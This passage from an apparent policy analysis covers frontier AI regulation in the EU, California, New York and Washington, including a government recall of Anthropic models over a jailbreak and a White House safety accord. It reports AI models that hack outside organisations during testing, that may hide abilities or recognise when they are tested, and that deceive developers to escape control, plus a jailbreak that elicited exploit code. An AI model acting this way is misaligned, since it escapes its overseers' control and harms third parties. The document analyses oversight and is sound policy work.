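Disasters are too rare to use for scoring developers, so a regulator would have to use more frequent events. The most direct equivalent of a backtest is to require developers to make predictions that the regulator can soon check. Before a release, for example, a developer could give an upper limit on how often expert testers will get past its filters, or how many serious incidents users will report in the first three months.

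Suppose a developer makes 50 such predictions a year, each with 95% confidence. If that confidence is accurate, it should get 2.5 wrong on average, as a sound trading model does. If the predictions are also independent, it has about a 10% chance of five or more failures, while a developer that is wrong twice as often as it should be has about a 43% chance of fewer than five. The Basel zones would therefore work almost unchanged. In practice, many of the predictions would concern the same model and could fail together, so the regulator should investigate a bad year before imposing a penalty.

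A developer could pass easily by setting every limit very high. Banks are discouraged from doing this because a higher risk estimate requires them to hold more capital. An AI regulator would have to create a similar deterrent, for instance by requiring stronger monitoring of a model whose developer predicts many incidents.

Incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, can also count, as can near misses, in which one safeguard fails and another prevents the harm. Near misses are more common than disasters and may reveal a weakness early. The regulator should adjust the number of incidents and near misses for how much people use the model, or popular models will look dangerous merely because they are popular. It should also consider how bad each one was, as bank supervisors do when a loss far exceeds the estimate.

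Near misses are easy to hide, however, and a regulator that penalises each one gives developers a reason to stop looking for them. It would do better to penalise concealment and count prompt reports in the developer's favour. Even then, a rise in reported near misses could mean that a model has become more dangerous or that the developer has become better at noticing problems. Outside testers who look for the same failures would help the regulator tell which explanation is right.

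Nobody knows how closely any of these events are related to catastrophes. A developer might predict filter failures very well and still be wrong about whether a model is hiding an ability, since successful hiding produces no incidents. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one. If a model's ordinary behaviour often surprises its developer, the developer probably does not understand the model well enough for a regulator to trust the developer's judgment about the worst cases. A good score may only mean that the developer has not met those cases yet.

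## The EU, California and New York: laws built on the developer's own framework

Bank regulators write the formula for how much capital a bank must hold and let banks supply the estimates that go into it. The first laws on frontier AI leave more to the company. In the European Union and California, and from 1 January 2027 in New York, a developer writes its own safety framework, decides how much risk to accept and judges whether each model stays within that limit. The laws differ mainly in what an authority can do when it disagrees with the developer.

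| Law | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who first judges whether a model meets it | What the authority can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under its Code of Practice | The developer, which must justify its choice | The developer | Demand information, test the model, require safeguards, take the model off the market or fine the company |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Seek a fine if the developer broke its own framework, failed to report or made false statements |
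| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | The legislature, in general terms | The developer | Sue over the release itself |
| The RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | The developer | Much the same as in California |

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55* of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The article doesn't set a level at which a risk becomes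 unacceptable.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must prove "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the first 26 signatories. Meta had said it would not sign. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, also lists Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have accepted the safety chapter.

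The experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement printed with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff, which would be at least six for each company.

### How a developer sets its own limit

A signatory must examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable "tiers" of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. It then applies the method to the model and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards or hold the model back, and then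 assess it again.

The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for capabilities the tests failed to bring out and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The second requirement could work like a bank's backtest, since a developer whose earlier assessments proved too optimistic should leave a wider margin next time. But the Code doesn't specify how much wider, so the developer decides that too.

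In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Strasbourg court examined Switzerland's climate targets closely and left it more freedom over the means. The Code lets the developer make the initial decision on both targets and means. It limits that freedom by requiring the developer's framework to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If one company adopts a stricter test or safeguard, the AI Office can ask the others why they haven't, much as agreement among European states narrows a state's margin in Strasbourg. Comparing developers is less useful for judging how much risk is acceptable, because they might all accept too much.

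The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which covers the test results, the weaknesses of its safeguards and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model received and produced. This gives the AI Office some raw evidence, which the FAA lacked on MCAS, but five examples are a small sample. If a model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in one case out of ten, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five examples revealed it (0.9^5). With 50 examples, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and it should do so for important tests.

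The developer has to deliver the report by the time it releases the model, but doesn't need anyone's approval first. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The interim report must justify the release but need not contain the test results, so the Office might not see those results until three weeks after the public gets the model. That delay may be tolerable if the company can switch the model off, but not if anybody can download its weights.

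Later reports partly make up for this, as the regular reviews of Heathrow's night flights did in Hatton. A developer must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months, and sooner if an incident or a change in the model undermines the report's reasoning.

The Code also covers how a company assigns responsibility for risk. A developer meets these rules if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. A similar rule would have barred a Boeing engineer from designing a feature and then approving it for the FAA.

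### When outsiders must test the model

The Code requires a developer to run its own tests and also bring in qualified evaluators who do not depend on it financially or otherwise. A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

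Under the second exception, the earlier model can be one that was already on the market when the Code appeared, or one whose risks the developer found acceptable, as long as the AI Office has received the report on it. The Office need not have agreed with that report, or even read it. A developer's unexamined finding about one model can therefore exempt the next from outside testing. This resembles the American telephone fund, where a charge counts as approved if the regulator does nothing for 14 days.

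The Code's terms for outside evaluators are fairly good when they take part. Kodama and Chen note that it recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release, and access to a version with minimal safeguards where one exists. After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access. The developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

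These evaluators could bring the AI Office evidence that the developer would prefer to leave out. But the developer publishes the criteria for choosing them and decides who gets access. An evaluator that hopes for access to the next model may also soften its criticism of the current one.

### What the AI Office can do if it disagrees

Since August 2026 the AI Office has had increasingly severe powers. It can start by demanding documents and further information under the European Commission's *Article 91*. It can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access to the model's weights, its source code and everything else the developer's own staff can use. It can also make the developer turn off its logs, so that the developer cannot record what the Office does with the model. When the Commission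 checks whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request stronger safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it appears at first sight that the developer has broken the law.

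Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a request or for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. It can fine a developer for withholding access to a model or supplying misleading information even if the developer has broken no other rule.

With these powers, the AI Office could decide for itself whether a model is safe enough, but in practice the law makes it easier to leave a developer's finding alone than to overturn it. The developer has to justify its finding, but once the model is on the market, the Office needs a substantiated concern before it can require better safeguards. If the justification is merely weak, the Office may do better to argue that the developer failed in its duty to assess the risk, which is an infringement even if the model turns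 out to be safe.

The Commission can also close a case by making the developer's promises binding. It may reopen the case if the developer breaks a promise, if the information behind the decision was false or incomplete, or if the risk changes significantly. The Office can therefore withdraw deference on grounds the developer knows in advance.

### Extra trust for companies that sign

Signing the Code earns a developer lighter supervision. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that they benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about their methods. If a company had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it comply. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when setting fines.

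Developers that do not sign the Code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. They should also explain how their measures compare with the Code's.

The AI Office needs to ask Meta more questions if Meta has told it less, which explains some of the extra questioning. The office is deferring to signatories only if Meta supplies the same documents as they do and still gets closer scrutiny. There is some case for such deference, since a company that accepts public commitments has more to lose by breaking them. But a signatory receives the extra trust at the outset, on a promise about future conduct, whereas Boeing had to show the FAA eight months of comparable results before it recovered one limited task.

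The AI Office also prefers dialogue to formal orders. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue fails. A small office can learn a lot this way, especially from engineers who would be more guarded in a legal dispute, but outsiders cannot tell whether the dialogue changed anything.

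### From questions to possible investigations

Before August, the Commission could only ask for access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began.

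Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the first formal requests, in August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said some developers had not received requests because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them. Their earlier cooperation had apparently spared them a formal request, though perhaps only because they had already answered the questions.

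The Commission took a harder line on the summer's hacking incidents. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, one of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. By the end of July, the Commission was talking to both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It sent them formal requests in the autumn, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

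In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

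The Commission has moved from conversation to formal questions in a few months, after finding the companies' own accounts inadequate. Whether it can go further depends partly on a gap in the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

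The Code is broader here, since it commits signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, and a company can breach the Code without breaking the Act. If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the AI Office may have the least power over a developer's riskiest work.

### How EU courts would review the AI Office

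If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts. When a decision involves complex technical judgment, those courts normally leave the assessment to the Commission and check whether it followed the proper procedure, got the facts right and avoided a "manifest error", a mistake serious enough to make its conclusion implausible. This review can still be fairly demanding. Since Commission v Tetra Laval, a 2005 merger case, the courts have also asked whether the evidence was accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it could support the conclusion.

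Its procedural side comes from Technische Universität München (1991). The university had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty, available only if nobody in the Community made an equivalent. The Commission consulted a group of experts and refused. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed room to make complex technical judgments, but held that this made procedural guarantees even more important. The Commission had to examine every relevant aspect carefully and impartially, let the university state its views and give adequate reasons.

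The Commission failed on all three points. Nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the scientific fields involved, the university had been unable to explain its needs to them, and the Commission's written reasons were inadequate. The Commission had told the court that it always followed the group's opinion because it had no other information about the instruments. An AI Office that accepted developers' findings because it had no tests of its own would be in much the same position.

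The courts have also distinguished how large a risk is from how much risk to accept. In Pfizer Animal Health (2002), Pfizer challenged an EU ban on adding one of its antibiotics to animal feed. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate danger to people, but the court upheld the ban. It reasoned that public institutions decide what level of risk society should bear and may act before the science is settled, though they need reasons of comparable scientific quality to depart from expert advice. The Commission could rely on this case if it rejected a developer's finding while the evidence was incomplete, and signatories to the Code have recognised the precautionary principle.

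The Court of Justice reviews fines more closely because it has "unlimited jurisdiction" over them, so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine instead of only checking the Commission's reasoning. If a developer received both a fine and an order to withdraw its model, judges could therefore defer more to the Commission on the order than on the fine.

The courts would mostly hear complaints that the AI Office had been too strict. Someone who thought the Office too lenient would usually have to show that its decision affected them directly and individually, and would find it very hard to force the Commission to open a case. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new complaint and whistleblower tools for reporting suspected violations, but a report does not oblige the Office to act. So an official who worries about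 losing in court has more reason to defer to a developer than to overrule it.

### California: a duty to keep one's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state much less power over a release. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Kodama and Chen explain that these large developers must each publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk. The framework is then legally binding, and a company that breaks it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million.

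The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model. It does not specify how likely such an incident must be before a developer has to withhold a model. It lists the topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors, but lets the developer decide what the framework says about them. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for departing from its framework, but not merely for accepting too much risk.

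SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how well the company follows its framework. The law excuses a wrong statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless developer is not protected. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anybody make a weapon, and later learns that the model had been hiding the ability. The exception would probably apply if the company had tested carefully. The company would find it much harder to rely on the exception if an outside evaluator had warned it that the model seemed to recognise when it was being tested.

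This is a sensible rule for statements about an uncertain science, because developers would reveal very little if every mistaken forecast led to a fine. It is a less suitable standard for releasing a model, because a reasonable mistake can do as much damage as an unreasonable one.

California's deadlines for reporting incidents are generally longer than the EU's.

| | Deadline for a first report |
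|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |

The definitions of an incident may matter more. The EU's Code expressly includes cyberattacks, so a developer would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face within five days, assuming the rules cover models in testing. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have begun to happen. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer could plausibly conclude that SB 53 did not require it to report a break-in that happened during a test and hurt nobody.

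SB 53 does go further in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. It also protects employees who work on risk and report serious dangers. Their reports could be the state's best source of unfavourable evidence, because SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model.

SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it counts as breaking SB 53. This resembles Strasbourg's presumption of equivalent protection, but it covers only incident reports, and California checks the rule before relying on it. The state must also end the designation if the rule no longer qualifies.

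### New York: a public limit, later removed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than SB 53. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if the release would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would have judged the risk first, but the attorney general could have argued in court that its judgment was wrong, even if it had followed its own safety protocol. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

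Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law, dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Kodama and Chen note that its law requires more detailed frameworks than California's does. The amended law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and report on them each year.

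There was a case for removing the ban. "Unreasonable" gives a developer little guidance before a release, and a court would probably have applied the word only after something had gone wrong. With the ban, developers would also have faced different duties in two large states. But judges routinely decide whether companies took unreasonable risks with other dangerous products, and they could have looked to industry practice and expert evidence. The amended law mostly requires a developer to do what it said it would, whereas under the original, a developer with a weak framework could still have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model.

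### Whether self-written rules reward vague promises

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that makes beginners more than 20% better at a weapons-related task. Its rival promises "appropriate measures" if it considers the risk significant. Both then find a 25% improvement and release their models anyway. Only the first developer has clearly broken its framework, although it made the more useful promise. If the first developer expects this result, it can also weaken its promise beforehand, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

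Defenders of these laws can answer that nobody knew the right thresholds in 2025. Letting developers write their own produces a range of approaches, and legislators can later turn the best into common rules. Publishing the frameworks also has some effect, because journalists, customers and outside raters can see which ones are vague. And if a promise is binding, even a modest one, a company can't quietly abandon it when a competitor gets ahead.

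This answer is stronger in the EU than in California. The Code requires measurable tiers, so a signatory cannot rely on "appropriate measures" alone. The signatory must also explain each change to the AI Office, which can reject the explanation. California can require a framework to cover a topic but has little power over how well it does so.

A precise threshold also achieves little if nobody can check the result. The open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about their tests and computing power, and to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. Without that capacity to verify, a developer with a precise threshold could still choose a test that its model was likely to pass.

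Authorities could reduce the incentive to be vague without writing the thresholds themselves. Courts often interpret an unclear term in an insurance contract in the policyholder's favor, because the insurer wrote it. Authorities could similarly interpret "significant" risk in a safety framework as a cautious reader would, unless the developer had defined it before testing. They could also examine vague frameworks more often and more closely, so that developers would face less supervision if they committed to a number.

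## Washington in 2026: voluntary testing, export controls and the White House accord

No US federal law requires developers to show that their frontier models are safe. Yet in less than four months of 2026, the federal government invited developers to share their models for testing, forced two models off the market, and then signed an agreement under which companies largely regulate themselves.

### The June executive order

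The change in policy began in April, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

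The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using what the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes as classified benchmarks. This takes an important judgment away from developers, whereas the FAA had relied on Boeing to say which design changes were significant. But a developer still chooses whether to show the government an unreleased model. The benchmarks also measure only the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the framework might not cover a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon.

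The order doesn't set out what happens if a model does alarmingly well on these tests. Under its terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models, because "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The government would learn more about a model, but the developer would still decide whether to release it.

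The licensing clause is narrower than it sounds. It stops officials from citing the order as authority for a licensing system, but the order gives nobody a right to sue if the government departs from it, and it preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, describing it at launch as a model it had "made safe for general use".

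Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains the basis for that finding. Before the launch, the company's own staff, the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, and that people would also find narrower jailbreaks. It therefore added monitoring to catch successful attacks and kept customers' data for 30 days to study those attacks.

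Anthropic concluded that these measures made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. Ziosi and colleagues warn about using the market as a baseline in this way. Anthropic had also made its judgment despite officials' attempts to persuade it to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

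At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive suspending access to both models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and the company's own employees. The directive relied on export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Transformer argues that the government knew this would happen and used a rule about foreigners to block Americans' access too.

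Which legal power the government uses also affects what a court can do. The main export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most Administrative Procedure Act review, including the State Farm test of an agency's reasoning. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but those are harder to win.

### Two reasons for one decision

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official gave Axios a different reason, saying that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks.

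These reasons call for different remedies. A developer can repair a weak safeguard, but it cannot fix vulnerabilities in the government's computers by changing its model. If the government mainly needed time, it could have ordered a delay with an end date. A developer also cannot easily regain trust without knowing which concern to address.

Anthropic tested the first concern by giving the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and at least eight models, some much weaker than Fable, wrote equivalent exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. The results do not quite show that the safeguards were sound, because a trick that unlocks a harmless task may help someone find one that unlocks a harmful task. The public's information about the dispute also comes mainly from Anthropic, which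 had an interest in restoring its product, and the government may have had evidence it could not disclose.

Even so, the procedure was poor. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The government had helped test the safeguards before the launch, so it could have specified then which results would make it object. Instead it withdrew its trust three days after the release, based on another company's finding, while the framework for such decisions was still unwritten. The finding was useful because a regulator needs outsiders to look for what the developer missed, but it also needs to check their findings before ordering a recall.

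### How the models returned

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users one by one.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company had also made four commitments to the government:

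- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work with other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing

It is unclear which of these changes persuaded the government. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to the commitments, while the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* mentions the added safeguards. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the recall. If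 Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards in place on the day of the order.

Anthropic regained two models in under three weeks by fixing a single known weakness and promising future cooperation. Boeing took far longer to regain one limited task. Anthropic's quick recovery may have been reasonable if the original fear was exaggerated, but if the fear was justified, fixing one jailbreak is weak evidence that no other serious ones remain undiscovered. A better test would be to give outside experts the repaired model and measure how much time and skill they need to find a similarly serious jailbreak.

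The larger problem was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The right-hand column of the table applies it to the Amazon finding. These scores are inferred from Anthropic's description and do not come from the company.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon finding |
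|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low, since it mainly found flaws in software |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two | Uncertain, since the request was simple but the flaws seem to have been minor |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Uncertain |

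Such a scale would help a regulator explain its decisions and treat competitors alike. Developers may well be best placed to describe jailbreaks, but the score that justifies a recall depends on how much risk the public should bear. If developers also choose that score, the government will have deferred to them on acceptable risk, the decision it was trying to take back.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

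The government limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without a formal order. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it instead offered a preview to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

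OpenAI could in theory have refused this request, but refusing would have been risky because the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models just two weeks earlier. An informal request is also harder to review than an order. OpenAI had no decision to challenge in court, and outsiders do not know what the government checked during those 12 days or whether it learned anything.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators have written to ask for information about it, according to the Center for American Progress.

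There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Publishing the NSA's tests could reveal which attacks worry the agency most and help attackers choose their methods. Developers could also adjust their models to pass a test they had seen. A government also has to act quickly if a jailbreak really does let a public model hack at an expert level, because criminals could use the model during months of hearings.

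These arguments justify hiding the contents of a test and sometimes acting before a hearing. They do little to justify hiding who decides, how long the decision may take, what evidence counts or how a developer can appeal. The government could publish those rules and keep the tests classified. It could also make an emergency order expire after, say, two weeks unless officials give the developer written reasons to extend it. This rule would have allowed the June recall but forced the government to explain it by the end of the month.

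The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, and says experts across the political spectrum agree. It worries that officials could secretly favour friends, for example by giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election. It adds that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family had invested go ahead.

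Neither the think tank nor Transformer objects to government control as such. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Transformer argues that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. But Transformer complains that the June decision was "arbitrary" and followed no agreed threshold or formal test. It was also hard to tell whether officials were worried about the model or wanted to hurt Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already tried to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

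### Four layers of self-policing

After the summer's hacking incidents, the government did not extend its control over releases. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company is to:

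1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems
2. have an internal team check that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems

The accord is broader than the June order in one respect, because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. It also covers training, when some of the worst incidents have happened. A board committee that hears directly from auditors could learn of problems that managers would prefer to keep quiet. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the New York Times revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months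 before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

According to the accord's text, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, auditors assess whether controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. This is a weakness because an auditor could truthfully report that a filter works as designed even if the design lets too much through. The accord doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, and nobody outside the company can stop a release because of a bad audit. The company also chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

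Trump defended this approach by pointing to the companies' expertise. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes him as saying the models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. That is an argument for deferring to developers on how a model works. But the government had taken part in testing Fable 5 a few months earlier, so outside review is evidently possible.

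Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no penalty for breaking it. A public promise still has some force, because customers, investors and employees can hold a company to it. The accord also mentions that its measures might later become law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both described it as a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open.

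Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center takes the opposite view, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm. Duball mentions one liability case, a class action in California over the break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even though its models acted autonomously. A judge in such a case does not have to defer to the developer's safety finding. But the case comes only after the damage, and a company that caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to pay for it.

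### The task force and its deadlines

Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to chair it, with three deputies. One of them is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Michael's presence does not prove bias, but a task force that supervises Anthropic would be more credible without someone who was so recently in a dispute with it.

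The task force started work in October with a 120-day deadline. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It had no law under which to punish such a failure, but after June every developer knew that the government could use a different law.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines agreed with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

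| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

The dates make it possible to check, at least on paper, whether a company has kept its promises. But companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. This order would help if the auditors helped to make the standards stricter, but it is a problem if a company picks an auditor and then writes standards that both expect the company to meet. The companies have also set no date for finishing an audit, and the pledges remain voluntary.

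### What the Senate has considered

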